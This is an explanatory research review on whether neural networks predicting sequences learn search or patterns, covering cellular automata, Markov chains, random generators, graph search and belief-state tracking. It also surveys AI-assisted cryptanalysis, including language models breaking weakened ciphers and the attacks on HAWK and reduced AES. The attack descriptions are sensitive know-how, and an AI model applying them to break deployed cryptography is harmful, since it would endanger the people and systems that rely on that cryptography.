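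Doubling the number of steps to eight would be a simple way to rule out the table. Then 24 visible cells would matter instead of 12, making 16.8 million combinations. Each would appear about twice in a training set of the same size, too rarely for a model to learn them one by one. Transformers have already learned eight steps of Rule 30 in the forward direction, so the experiment should be feasible.

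### Missing rows in a Markov chain

A Markov chain chooses each symbol at random, with probabilities that depend only on the symbol before it. In the second experiment by Finzi and colleagues, each chain had eight symbols and its own random table of probabilities, with one row for each possible preceding symbol. The network received the table with h rows missing and then predicted a sequence of 512 symbols from that chain.

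If the row for the current symbol is in the table, the network only has to look it up. Otherwise it can estimate the row by counting how often each symbol has followed the current one. Suppose the row for C is missing, C has appeared ten times, and D followed it six times. If all possible rows were equally likely at the start, the best estimate adds one to the count for each of the eight possible next symbols, so D gets a probability of (6 + 1)/(10 + 8), or 39%. After 100 appearances of C, 60 of them followed by D, the estimate rises to 61/108, or 56%.

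The networks reached the lowest loss possible with both methods combined. They first learned to look up the given rows, and for a while they appear to have used each symbol's overall frequency to make predictions for the missing rows. Later they learned to count what followed each symbol. Epiplexity was highest when some but not all rows were missing, because only then does the network need both methods.

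The counts contain all the information the sequence provides about a missing row, so the network doesn't need a list of candidates. Each new observation improves the estimate a little. Even a network that counts badly does better than one that doesn't count, so training can approach the right method gradually. As with Rule 30, the network learns a method that isn't in the program behind the data, but this case is clearly pattern learning.

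Finzi and colleagues argue that the need to infer hidden inputs arises whenever training rewards a model for the probability it gives to an existing example, whether or not the model predicts one symbol at a time. This is because calculating that probability is often harder than generating a new example. A variational autoencoder, for instance, generates a whole image from a few hidden numbers. Training it requires a second network that infers those numbers from existing images, but generating new images doesn't require that network.

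### What a partial search would gain

A network that starts to search will at first test only some of the candidates. Whether training rewards this partial search depends on the total number of candidates.

Take a hash followed by its plaintext of 40 random bits. A predictor that tests 2²⁰, or about a million, of the 2⁴⁰ possible texts finds the right one with a probability of 2⁻²⁰. If it does, it saves all 40 bits. If it doesn't, it can at least exclude the texts it has tested, which saves 0.0000014 bits. On average the search lowers the loss by

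40 · 2⁻²⁰ + 1.44 · 2⁻²⁰ ≈ 0.00004 bits

The table gives the same calculation for other lengths.

| Length of the secret | Average saving from testing one candidate | Candidates to test for an average saving of 1 bit |
|---|---|---|
| 5 bits | 0.2 bits | 5 |
| 10 bits | 0.011 bits | 90 |
| 20 bits | 0.00002 bits | 49,000 |
| 40 bits | 0.00000000004 bits | 27 billion |

With a 5-bit secret, a network that learned to test a single candidate would already save 0.2 bits, and it could add more candidates one at a time. With a 40-bit secret, it would have to learn to compute the hash and test a million texts before it saved 0.00004 bits. The hidden-cell experiment uses secrets of at most five bits, so even if its networks do search, that is little evidence about whether training would produce a search for a long secret.

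### The cost of predicting permuted congruential generators

If trying every candidate takes more operations than a network performs, the network must be doing something else. Tao and Barkeshli compared their networks for permuted congruential generators (PCGs) with a brute-force program that tries every multiplier, increment and starting state. For a modulus m, there are m/4 suitable multipliers and m/2 increments, and the first output leaves √m possible states. Identifying the right combination takes about five outputs, each with six operations, so brute force needs

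m/4 · m/2 · √m · 5 · 6 = 3.75 · m^2.5 operations

The computation the networks needed to read and predict a sequence grew only as m^0.53, mainly because they had to read about √m/2 outputs to reach 90% accuracy. For much longer sequences, comparing every position with every other would account for most of the computation, which would then grow in proportion to m.

At the largest modulus tested, 2²², these formulas give 1.4 × 10¹⁷ operations for brute force and 8 × 10¹⁰ for the network, less than a millionth as many. The network therefore can't be trying every combination. It could still be searching in stages, for example by finding the lowest bits first, which would involve far fewer candidates.

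The comparison leaves out the computation used in training. By Tao and Barkeshli's formula, training the network for modulus 2²² took about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, not counting its earlier training on smaller moduli. That is roughly 90 times as many as brute force needs to break one sequence, so the network would have to predict about 90 sequences before it saved any computation. At modulus 2¹⁶, where brute force needs far fewer operations, it would have to predict about 500,000. Brute force is also the weakest method to compare against, since it ignores the structure that classical attacks on these generators use.

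### Signs that could separate the two

Five kinds of evidence can help show whether a network searches. Researchers have collected some of this evidence, but several of the most useful tests have only been proposed.

| Evidence | If the network searches | If it has learned a pattern | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation per prediction | Doubles with each hidden bit | Can grow much more slowly | Measured for PCGs, proposed for Rule 30 |
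| Losses on single examples | Near zero on a few, near chance on the rest | Slightly below chance on many | Proposed |
| New keys | Still works | Works only if the keys share the pattern | Tested on generators, proposed for hashes |
| More layers or written steps | Cover more candidates | Can also help | Tested on generators, automata and graphs |
| Internal activity | Represents candidates and uses them | Represents no candidates | Tested on graphs, proposed for Rule 30 |

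For Rule 30, one could train networks of many sizes until they stop improving and record the smallest that succeeds for each number of hidden cells, h. If the required size roughly doubled with each added cell, that would be better evidence of enumeration than a long training run. However, a table would grow in the same way, so the number of steps would have to be large enough to rule one out.

Average loss doesn't distinguish complete success on a few examples from slight success on many. Suppose a network's average loss is 19 bits on a random 20-bit text that follows its hash. If the network tests 49,000 candidate texts, it predicts about 5% of the texts with almost no loss and has a loss of 19.9 bits on each of the others. If it has instead found a weakness in the hash that reveals one bit, its loss is 19 bits on every text. Anyone with access to the individual losses could tell which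 method the network uses.

A network that had memorised 49,000 hashes would show the same losses as one that tests 49,000 candidates, because the second network's weights, and so its list of candidates, stay fixed. Adding a salt, a random number that is hashed with the text and printed beside the hash, would distinguish the two. With a new salt for every pair, testing candidates would still work, but memorised hashes would be useless.

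Success with new keys does not by itself show that a network searches. The networks for linear and permuted congruential generators also handled new multipliers and increments, at least partly by using repeating bits. By contrast, a network that has learned one hidden XOR rule stores the positions the rule uses in its weights, and would fail if those positions changed.

Extra layers also help both search and pattern learning. Tao and Barkeshli found that after reading about 500 outputs, a one-layer network reached 98.6% accuracy on a PCG with a 14-bit state but only 44.2% with a 16-bit state. A six-layer network was right 22.8% of the time after about 64 outputs, compared with 0.4% for guessing. More depth let the networks use fewer outputs, but the improvement could come from learning a better pattern or from more stages of search.

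Writing out intermediate steps changed the networks' method more visibly in an experiment with Rule 54, a cellular automaton that produces moving patterns. Finzi and colleagues trained some networks to predict the row after 64 steps directly, and others to write out every fourth row along the way. With limited compute, direct prediction gave a shorter total description of the data, and the epiplexity of those networks rose as they apparently learned how the patterns travel and collide. Above a certain amount of compute, the networks that wrote out steps suddenly did better and had lower epiplexity. They had probably learned to run the rule itself, which takes a short program but many steps. Writing out the state only every 8, 16 or 32 steps gave no such advantage.

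The most direct evidence would come from a network's internal activity. In the small Rule 30 example, six candidates remain after the first output cell, and three of them produce a 1 next. Researchers could train a simple classifier to read from the network's activity whether 010 is still possible. They could then change the activity so that the classifier labels 010 as excluded. If the network averages over candidates, its probability for a 1 should fall from 3/6 to 2/5. There is no reason to expect this change from a network that relies on a table.

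### A search that training doesn't reward

Researchers have made the most progress with internal evidence on graphs, where the search space is small and they know the correct answer. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) used a graph with several separate paths leading from one starting point. The network reads the graph's connections in random order, along with the start and the goal, and must write out the path from start to goal.

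One can solve this by tracing the connections back from the goal. Exactly one connection leads into each point on the path, so this gives the right path without any wrong turns. It is easier than following each path outwards until one reaches the goal.

Transformers failed to learn either method, as did Mamba, another type of sequence network. Bachmann and Nagarajan attribute this to next-token training, in which the network always receives the correct earlier points when it predicts the next one. From the second step on, it can therefore just find the connection that leads out of the previous point. Only the first step requires finding where each path ends, so once the network has learned this shortcut, only that step trains it to look ahead.

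With five paths, a network that has learned only the shortcut has a loss of log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, on the first step and none afterwards. It finds the whole path only when it guesses the first step correctly, one time in five. Learning to trace back half of the path wouldn't improve that guess, so this is another rule where partial learning doesn't reduce the loss.

When Bachmann and Nagarajan trained networks to predict several steps at once without seeing the correct earlier ones, some of them learned the task. The original failure is therefore better evidence about training than about what a transformer can compute. Tracing back from the goal would have been enough to solve the task, so failing at a search task doesn't prove that the task needs a search.

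### Reachable points inside a network

*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov et al., 2024) removed the shortcut by asking only for the next step towards the goal. The model was a six-layer transformer, and the graphs had up to 41 points and no loops. In ordinary random graphs the goal is usually one or two steps away, and a network trained on them did poorly when it had to look five steps ahead, although such cases did occur in training. A network trained on an even mix of short and long distances was almost perfect on every type of graph tested, including ones like Bachmann and Nagarajan's. The short distances may have given it the partial credit that the path task lacks.

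The researchers then looked for the method inside the network. They changed individual attention weights to find which connections affected the answer, and replaced points in the input to find what information those connections carried. They concluded that the network stores, for each point, a set of points reachable from it, and that each layer merges these sets. If 3 is in the set for 1, and 5 is in the set for 3, the next layer can add 5 to the set for 1. The distance covered can double with every layer, so six layers could in principle cover 64 steps.

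Saparov and colleagues checked 2,000 new graphs and traced an unbroken chain of such mergers from start to goal in almost all of them. They did not find these chains in an untrained network, so their method doesn't find mergers everywhere. They acknowledge that the network may also use other methods. Its mergers also fell short of the possible doubling. A network trained to look up to 12 steps ahead could manage 13 and 14 but no more, probably because training had never required larger sets.

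This is good evidence that a transformer can learn a search algorithm. But the algorithm depends on short connections in a graph combining into longer ones, so that twenty layers of mergers could cover a path of a million steps. As far as anyone knows, candidates for a SHA-256 preimage don't combine in this way, and ruling one out doesn't help rule out the others, so the same twenty layers could not test a million texts.

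Saparov and colleagues trained 14 networks for each graph size, and the share that learned the task fell almost to zero as the graphs grew. Networks with more parameters reduced the loss faster at first but did not find the full solution any sooner. The networks were small, and the researchers don't rule out that much larger ones would behave differently.

They also cite work by Jenner and colleagues on a chess-playing network as evidence of shallow search within a single forward pass. Chess is harder to interpret than a graph. A network that represents a likely later move has looked ahead, but it may have recognised a familiar sequence of moves without comparing it with any others.

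### When networks learn a shortcut instead

Whether a network learns the algorithm can depend on whether it has enough layers to solve its training examples. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) proved in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* that a simplified transformer with L layers can decide whether two points in a graph are connected, provided that any two connected points in the graph are at most 3ᴸ steps apart. For two layers, the limit is nine steps.

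If most training graphs are within this limit, the network learns the correct algorithm. Graphs beyond the limit push it towards a rule of thumb based on how many connections each point has. This rule is often right because points with many connections are more likely to belong to the same large group. When Ye and colleagues removed the graphs that were too large, both the simplified network and standard transformers learned the exact algorithm.

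Hard examples can thus prevent a network from learning a search that it could have used on easier ones. This is another reason to doubt that hash-first pairs would teach a network to search, since a forward pass can't recover long random texts from their hashes. A training set that started with very short texts would be a fairer test.

A network can also solve a connectivity task almost perfectly without search. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) compares grids with graphs made up of separate chains. Transformers reached almost perfect accuracy on new pairs of points in grids, but on the chains their test loss kept growing. The paper suggests that the networks place the points of a grid in a space with few dimensions and compare their positions. If every connection in a grid leads right or up, for example, (2, 3) is connected to (5, 4) because neither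 coordinate decreases. Separate chains have no such simple map. A network that compares coordinates can therefore answer the same kind of question as well as one that merges sets of points.

### Searching in written steps

A network that writes down its steps can go back after a wrong turn. In depth-first search, it moves forward through unvisited points until it reaches a dead end, then returns to the last point with an untried branch. Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, proved that two layers are enough to choose each step of such a search efficiently. The information that a layer must pass to one position grows with the square of the number of points if there is only one layer, but only slightly faster than the number of points if there are two.

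More layers let the network look ahead before it commits to a branch. Ma and Sojoudi construct networks with k layers, for k of at least 3, that look 1 + 2^(k−3) steps ahead, which is five steps with five layers and 129 with ten. Looking further ahead avoids some dead ends but doesn't guarantee a shorter search on every graph.

They also proved that, with carefully chosen training data, a two-layer transformer learns depth-first search through an idealised form of gradient training, and that the search works on graphs absent from that data. In Saparov and colleagues' experiments, three-layer networks also learned depth-first search, but training became harder as the graphs grew, and larger networks needed more computation in total. The theorem shows that training can find a written search, but the experiments suggest that this often takes a great deal of training.

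Written search is much easier to recognise than search inside a forward pass, because the text contains the failed branches as well as the successful one. This would also be true of a search for a preimage. A 40-bit search requires about half a million forward passes of a billion-parameter network. If the network wrote one token per pass, its output would be as long as several novels, whereas a model that had found a weakness in the hash could give the answer at once.

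## How do learned models fare against real hashes and ciphers?

A model could use a weakness in SHA-256 to predict a text from its hash without trying every candidate. Cryptographers have looked for such a weakness for more than twenty years, and researchers now also use neural networks and language models to attack hashes and ciphers. These attacks have succeeded mostly against weakened versions or designs that never became standards.

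### The 64 rounds of SHA-256

SHA-256 pads a text and divides it into blocks of 512 bits. It treats each block as sixteen 32-bit words, W₀ to W₁₅, and mixes them into a state of eight 32-bit words, called a to h, which start at fixed public values. Each of the 64 rounds calculates two numbers:

T₁ = h + Σ₁(e) + Ch(e, f, g) + K + W

T₂ = Σ₀(a) + Maj(a, b, c)

Here W is the message word for the round, K is a public constant, and every addition keeps only the lowest 32 bits. Σ₀ and Σ₁ each XOR three rotated copies of a word. Ch takes a bit from f where e has a 1 and from g where e has a 0, and Maj takes the majority of three bits. Each word then moves along one place, so the old a becomes the new b and so on, except that the new a is T₁ + T₂ and the new e is d + T₁. A change in one message word alters two words of the state in the same round and can reach all eight within four rounds.

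The first sixteen rounds use W₀ to W₁₅. Each later round uses a new word calculated from four earlier ones. For example, W₁₆ is the sum of W₀, W₉ and scrambled copies of W₁ and W₁₄. After the last round, the function adds the starting values to the state. For a text that fits in one block, the result is the hash.

Anyone who knows the message words can undo SHA-256's rounds one by one. A four-character text fills W₀, and the padding rules fix the other fifteen words. If SHA-256 had only sixteen rounds, an attacker could subtract the starting values from the hash, undo fifteen rounds with the known words, and compute W₀ from the result. With seventeen rounds this no longer works directly, because undoing the last round requires W₁₆, which depends on the unknown W₀, as do most of the later words.

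### Cutting rounds to set the difficulty

Cryptographers measure how close they are to breaking a function by attacking versions with fewer rounds. The difficulty can rise abruptly as rounds are added. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran et al., 2026) gives the example of AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data. Its 128-bit version has ten rounds. The best known attacks take about 2¹⁶ steps for five rounds, 2⁴⁰ for six and 2¹⁰⁰ for seven. At a billion steps per second, these attacks would take less than a millisecond, 18 minutes and 40 trillion years, respectively.

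In 2012, Khovratovich, Rechberger and Savelieva published a preimage attack on 45 rounds of SHA-256. It takes about 2^255.5 evaluations, compared with 2^256 for brute force, so it is only about 1.4 times as fast. The attack is of theoretical value because it shows that 45 rounds fall slightly short of ideal security.

The number of rounds also affects what a network could learn from pairs of hashes and texts. After one round, six words of the state are copies of public starting values, and the other two each equal W₀ plus a constant. A network could learn to read the lowest bit of W₀ first and then the others, and each bit would lower its loss. After sixteen rounds, it would have to undo fifteen rounds in sequence. If a network trained only on the full 64 rounds fails, we learn very little, because cryptographers know of no partial method that it could have found. Adding rounds one at a time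 would be more informative, since it would show where training stops working.

### Neural networks and the Speck cipher

In 2019, Aron Gohr used this kind of adjustable difficulty to test neural networks on Speck-32/64, a small cipher with 32-bit blocks, a 64-bit key and 22 rounds. He encrypted pairs of plaintexts that always differed in the same way, with a new random key for each pair. The network received either the two encrypted blocks or random data and had to classify which it was, a task where guessing would be right half the time. Gohr compared the network with the classical method, which looks up how often each possible difference between encrypted blocks occurs.

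| Rounds of Speck | Gohr's network | Classical table of differences |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 92.9% | 91.1% |
| 6 | 78.8% | 75.8% |
| 7 | 61.6% | 59.1% |
| 8 | 51.4% | 51.2% |

The network did slightly better throughout, but its accuracy fell to 51.4% at eight rounds, barely above chance. At that accuracy, a test needs about 11,000 pairs to put the result three standard errors above chance. Ordinary training failed at eight rounds, so Gohr trained that network in stages, starting with an easier version of the task. Networks for permuted congruential generators later needed similar staged training.

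Such a test can be used to attack the key. The attacker guesses part of the key for the last rounds, uses the guess to undo those rounds, and passes the result to the network. If the guess is right, the result has the regularities of data encrypted with fewer rounds. Otherwise, it usually looks random. Gohr used this method to attack 11 rounds in about 2³⁸ steps, compared with 2⁴⁶ for an earlier attack that used a similar amount of data.

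In 2021, Benamira, Gerault, Peyrin and Tan studied what Gohr's network had learned. They found that it used both the difference between the encrypted blocks and the likely differences one and two rounds earlier, which it could partly infer from the blocks. They then built a test that used the same information without a neural network and was about as accurate. The network had therefore learned a real regularity that the standard table did not capture. It did this without trying keys, and people could describe its method in ordinary cryptographic terms.

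The best attack on Speck that Fluri and colleagues list, from 2023, reaches 14 of the 22 rounds. It takes 2^60.6 steps and needs the encryptions of about 30% of all possible blocks.

### Four ways to get the right answer

A language model can match a text with its hash in four different ways, and three of them involve no weakness in the hash.

The simplest way for a model to produce a correct hash is to recall it. The SHA-256 hash of the empty string begins with e3b0c442 and appears in many manuals and forum posts, so a model can memorise it like any other phrase. It can also memorise the hashes of common passwords, but it can't recall the hash of a new, random text.

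A model can also compute the hash of a given text by writing out the steps. For one block, SHA-256 takes about 600 additions of 32-bit numbers and 350 bitwise operations. Writing these out at 40 tokens each would take about 38,000 tokens. Errors spread, so a single wrong digit in an early round makes nearly the whole hash wrong. If mistakes on different operations were independent, a model that got each operation right 99.9% of the time would finish without a mistake in 39% of attempts. At 99%, it would succeed less than once in ten thousand attempts.

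In 2023, Tom McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to decode a simple cipher that shifts every letter by a fixed number of places. It was right 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sentence, but only 13% when the answer was an unlikely one, although the procedure is the same for both. GPT-4 apparently wrote likely English even where the letters decoded to something else. GPT-4 is long out of date, so these figures don't show how well current models decode. But testers should use random strings as well as ordinary sentences, because a model can guess part of a sentence from its context.

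A model that can run code avoids both kinds of error, because it can call a standard program and get the correct hash every time. Code helps recover an input from its hash only if there are few enough candidates to try, as with a short password.

The remaining way is a new mathematical attack that recovers a long random text from its hash faster than brute force. Only such an attack would be relevant to whether prediction can break a hash. Even then, a model that predicts the text in a hash-first pair would have to carry out the attack within its forward passes, which is a stricter requirement than finding the attack over several days using a computer.

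### A benchmark of 191 cryptographic designs

Fluri and colleagues tested whether current language models can find attacks. Their benchmark contains 191 ciphers, hash functions and signature schemes, most of them rejected candidates from NIST standards competitions. A model receives a design's source code and has two hours to write a program that breaks it. The researchers then run the program against fresh secrets and give credit only if the attack works.

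Practical attacks were already known for 49 of the designs. For nearly all the other 142, the researchers found no published practical attack, so they also tested three weakened versions of each, with fewer rounds, shorter keys or other changes. The table gives the share that each model broke in at least one of two runs.

| Designs | Claude Mythos 5 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GLM-5.2 |
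|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known practical attack | 85.7% | 75.5% | 75.5% | 73.5% | 65.3% |
| Others, weakened (easy) | 35.7% | 19.3% | 17.1% | 22.1% | 14.3% |
| Others, weakened (medium) | 23.6% | 11.4% | 8.6% | 13.6% | 9.3% |
| Others, weakened (hard) | 16.9% | 8.5% | 7.7% | 7.0% | 8.5% |
| Others, full strength | 8.9% | 7.4% | 6.7% | 5.9% | 4.4% |

In the last row, the five models together broke 14 full-strength designs that had no known practical attack, but only two of those attacks exposed a flaw in the design itself. Ten relied on programming errors in the submitted code, and the other two used gaps in the written specification.

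One of these two was SpoC, a cipher that also protects messages from tampering. SpoC repeatedly scrambles its internal state with a public permutation that anyone can run backwards, so its security depends on keeping part of the state hidden. Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 independently found that the 128-bit version skips the first scrambling step when the message is empty. An attacker who has one encryption of an empty message and one of a single-block message can use this to learn the whole state after a single permutation, undo the permutation and read the key, all without a large search. Fluri and colleagues know of no earlier publication of this attack.

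The successful attacks on hash functions also used specific weaknesses. Khichidi-1, for example, reduces all its input so far to one 32-bit word. That word has only 4.3 billion possible values, so two of 80,000 random texts will probably produce the same one. When a design had no such flaw, the models often used a SAT solver, a general program that searches for values satisfying a logical formula. Mythos 5 tried this on weakened versions of the hash functions Skein and MD6, but the solver did not finish in time.

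Extra time helped Mythos 5 mainly with the programming. With sixteen hours instead of two, it broke 47 of the 49 designs with known attacks, up from 42. Among the other designs and their weakened versions, it succeeded on 57 tasks it had failed before, and in about 49 of those 57 it had already found the weakness during the two-hour run. For the full-strength designs, most of the additional successes again came from faulty code.

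### Remembered attacks and new ones

Most of the known attacks are old and well documented, so a model may remember one instead of working it out. It is not always clear from the transcripts which happened. In two of them, Mythos 5 wrote that it should analyse the code rather than recall the known attack, which suggests that it had some memory of that attack.

Fluri and colleagues therefore looked more closely at AIMer, a Korean signature scheme. Biryukov and colleagues published an efficient attack on it in May 2026, after every tested model's reported training cutoff. The attack works when someone reuses one secret with many different public values. Each public value gives the attacker more equations about the secret, so the difficulty depends on the number of values.

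Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 recovered the secret with unlimited public values, and Mythos 5 and the older Opus 4.7 did so with 150 and with 25. No model succeeded with 15 or 11, where the problem requires the new idea in the published attack. That attack handles 11 in about 33 hours. The successful models all used simpler algebra than Biryukov and colleagues did, and two of them also combined equations in pairs so that the secret cancelled, which the published attack does not do. These differences are fairly good evidence that the models derived their attacks themselves.

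### Attacks on HAWK and reduced AES

In July 2026, Anthropic published two attacks that its researchers had developed with Claude Mythos Preview. One was on HAWK, a signature scheme that NIST was considering as a standard. Cryptographers knew that finding a certain hidden symmetry in HAWK's lattice would help an attacker, but nobody had found a way to do it. Mythos found one after about 60 hours of work that cost roughly $100,000. For HAWK-256, a small version meant as a challenge, the attack reduced the expected number of steps needed to recover the key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸.

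HAWK's designers confirmed the attack and withdrew the scheme from NIST's selection process, according to Хакер's *ИИ-модель Mythos обнаружила недостаток в постквантовом алгоритме HAWK* (2026). Recovering a key from the small version takes an average of 3 hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. The attack remains impractical against the versions intended for real use, but they would need keys about twice as long to reach the promised security, which would reduce the efficiency that was HAWK's main attraction.

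The other attack targeted seven of the ten rounds of AES-128. It builds on a meet-in-the-middle attack, in which the attacker calculates forwards from the plaintexts and backwards from the encrypted blocks, and uses a large table to find where the two calculations agree. The earlier version had to repeat its table search for all 256 values of an unknown byte. Mythos found a fingerprint that stays the same whatever the byte is, so the search no longer has to be repeated. The fingerprint takes longer to compute, so the total gain is a factor of 200 to 800, depending on how it is measured, rather than exactly 256.

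The attack is still far from practical, since somebody with the key would have to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ plaintexts of the attacker's choice. The best earlier attack in Fluri and colleagues' list needs 2⁹⁷ plaintexts and 2⁹⁹ steps. The new one needs 256 times as many plaintexts but about a thousandth of the computation, based on the 2⁸⁹ steps given by Cryptography Engineering (2026). Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the encrypted plaintexts or the computation would be harder to obtain.

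Nobody has run the full seven-round attack. The Hacker News (2026) notes that Anthropic measured its parts and projected the total work required, and Хакер reports that the researchers recovered a complete key only for a toy cipher with a 24-bit key. Mythos developed the attack in about a week, but two researchers who were not cryptography experts then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

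Matthew Green, the cryptographer who writes Cryptography Engineering, considered the HAWK attack meaningful and the AES attack a modest advance. He noted that the HAWK attack introduces no fundamentally new mathematics and uses well-known ingredients. He also thought that checking such results had become the bottleneck. An attack implemented as a program is easy to check, though, because anyone can generate a key and see whether the program finds it.

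By this standard, one of Anthropic's preliminary results may be stronger than the AES attack. The best earlier attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for small devices, needed 2⁹⁸ pairs of plaintexts and 2⁸⁶ steps. Anthropic says Mythos found one that needs fewer than 2³⁰ plaintexts and recovers a key in under an hour on a desktop computer. The company had not yet published the details, and the attack does not extend to all 24 rounds.

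### Has anyone inverted a standard hash?

Models have broken some complete hash functions, but mainly by finding collisions. A collision is two different texts with the same hash, and the attacker may choose both. Finding one for an ideal 256-bit hash takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts, because that many texts form about 2²⁵⁵ pairs. Finding a preimage takes about 2²⁵⁶ attempts, because the text has to match one particular hash. A model predicting the text in a hash-first pair has to find a preimage, and being able to produce collisions does not help it do so. Researchers published a collision for SHA-1, NIST's older standard, in 2017, but nobody knows a practical way to invert it.

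On 20 November 2026, the Chinese AI company MiniMax reported that an internal model had found collisions for Waterfall-256 and Blender-256, two rejected candidates from NIST's competition for the SHA-3 standard. The Waterfall program takes 0.045 seconds on one processor core. The Blender program takes up to 2.3 seconds and breaks the design, whereas earlier models had only exploited errors in Blender's code. These are MiniMax's claims, but anyone who has the colliding texts can check the collisions by hashing both.

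Anthropic also mentions an improvement of less than a factor of ten to attacks on SHA-1, without saying whether the attacks find collisions or preimages. Even if they find preimages, the more favourable case, a factor of ten would reduce the search by only 3.3 bits, and brute force takes 2¹⁶⁰ attempts.

AI systems have made more progress on public-key cryptography, whose designs need more mathematical structure. *Устаревшее шифрование раскрыто за секунды* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's agents, working with researchers at the University of California San Diego and Inria, improved the best known attack on certain RSA signatures with 1,024-bit keys by a factor of 1,600. The attack works if the attacker controls at least about half of the data block to be signed. The agents also reduced the average work needed to factor each further key in a large batch by a factor of 30. That brings a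 list of prime products slightly closer to being predictable, but 1,024-bit keys are already obsolete, and the report says the results do not threaten keys of 2,048 bits or more.

Green's explanation is that public-key schemes rely on a few tidy mathematical problems, because the key's owner must be able to reverse the operation easily. Relatively few people have studied these problems closely, so good attacks may remain undiscovered. Symmetric ciphers like AES need no such structure, so their designers can mix the data in a deliberately messy way. SHA-256 is built in a similar style and has no secret key that would make it easy to invert. Green thought that AI systems would probably need entirely new techniques to make real progress on such designs, and that they had not yet shown the necessary insight. No person or AI system has yet published a practical way to invert any full-strength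 hash function standardised by NIST.

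## Does accurate prediction show that the hidden process was recovered?

Accurate prediction shows that a model's probabilities are close to the generator's, but different rules can produce the same sequences with the same probabilities. Someone who says that a model has recovered the process behind its data may mean any of three things:

- The model matches the generator's probabilities for the next symbol.
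- It tracks the hidden state, so its internal activity records whatever the past symbols reveal about that state.
- It contains the generator's own rule and computes each symbol as the generator does.

Log loss measures only the match in probabilities. The other two claims need separate evidence.

### Two generators with the same output

Suppose one program tosses a fair coin for each symbol and prints 1 for heads and 0 for tails. A second program also tosses a fair coin for each symbol, but it stores the latest toss as its hidden state and prints 1 if the next toss differs from it and 0 if they match.

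The rival program prints 0, 1, 1 whether it tosses heads, heads, tails, heads or tails, tails, heads, tails. Every string of n bits comes from exactly two of the 2ⁿ⁺¹ possible series of tosses, so every string has probability 2⁻ⁿ, as with the simpler program. A predictor that always gives 1 a probability of one half is therefore perfect for both programs, and it could not determine from any amount of output which one it is reading.

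Any output fits two series of coin flips, one ending in heads and the other in tails, so the output also reveals nothing about the hidden state. The predictor tracks as much of that state as the data reveal, which is none, and it contains nothing of the rival program's rule. The two programs' outputs differ only if someone interferes, for example by swapping in a two-headed coin, which makes the simple program print only 1s and the rival print only 0s.

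This problem is general. Infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate the same process, as *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) points out.

### Updating a belief over two symbols

Usually, past outputs do reveal something about the hidden state. An ideal predictor then keeps a probability for each possible state, and researchers call this list a belief state. Shai and colleagues illustrate it with a process that prints a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and repeats. Its three hidden states, "zero", "one" and "random", are named after what it will print next.

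An observer who starts reading at an unknown point assigns each state a probability of 1/3. If the first symbol is a 1, the generator was either in state "one", which always prints a 1 (weight 1/3), or in state "random", which prints a 1 half the time (weight 1/6). The weights sum to 1/2, the probability of seeing a 1, and dividing by this sum gives 2/3 and 1/3. State "one" leads to "random" and "random" leads to "zero", so the observer now assigns probability 2/3 to "random" and 1/3 to "zero".

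The next symbol is a 0. State "zero" always prints a 0 (weight 1/3) and leads to "one". State "random" prints a 0 half the time (2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3) and leads to "zero". The weights are equal, so the process is now in "one" or "zero" with probability 1/2 each.

| Next symbol's state | Before any symbol | After 1 | After 1, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| One | 1/3 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Random | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |

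In general, if b(i) is the current probability of state i, the updated probability of state j after symbol x is

b′(j) = Σᵢ b(i) · P(x, j | i) / P(x)

where P(x, j | i) is the probability that the generator prints x and moves to j when it is in i, and P(x) is the total weight.

A belief state can contain more than the prediction of the next symbol. The next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1 after the sequence 1, 0 and after 0, 1. But after 0, 1 the observer knows that the random bit comes next and that a 0 will follow it, while after 1, 0 the probability that the symbol after next is a 0 is only 1/4. A predictor that merged the two beliefs would predict the next symbol equally well but would do worse on the one after it, unless it could reread the past.

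A predictor can track the hidden state perfectly without this calculation, because any three consecutive symbols in this process determine the state. A six-entry table, with entries such as "after 100 comes 1", gives the ideal prediction from the fourth symbol on without using transition probabilities. To show that a network does more than use such a table, researchers need processes in which no fixed number of recent symbols determines the state.

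### Belief states inside transformers

Shai and colleagues used two such processes. The first, called Mess3, has three hidden states and three symbols. Each belief state consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so it can be drawn as a point in a triangle. Together, these points form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales. The researchers trained a transformer on the symbols alone. They then used linear regression to predict the ideal belief state from the 64 numbers that represent each position after the last layer. The fractal appeared in a plane within the 64-dimensional space.

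A regression with this many inputs might produce a pattern by accident, so the researchers ran controls. The fractal emerged gradually during training. When they fitted the regression to only 20% of the inputs, the fractal also appeared on the remaining 80%. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, all the points collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

The other process outputs two random bits and then their XOR. The first bit doesn't help predict the second, but the predictor needs it to work out the XOR. The process has five hidden states and 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next symbol. Shai and colleagues found that the distances between belief states in the network closely matched the theoretical distances, with an R² of 0.95, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Distances between next-symbol predictions explained much less (0.31). No single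 layer contained the whole pattern, but all the layers together did.

This is good evidence that these transformers tracked the hidden state, including information they didn't need to predict the next symbol. Low loss alone wouldn't show this. Rick Goldstein set a transformer's weights by hand so that it predicts the XOR process perfectly without representing the belief states linearly. Recurrent networks carry a summary of the past from symbol to symbol, and a theorem shows that an optimal predictor's summary must contain everything relevant to the future. A transformer can use earlier positions at every step, and Shai and colleagues say that the theorem's implication for transformers is much less obvious.

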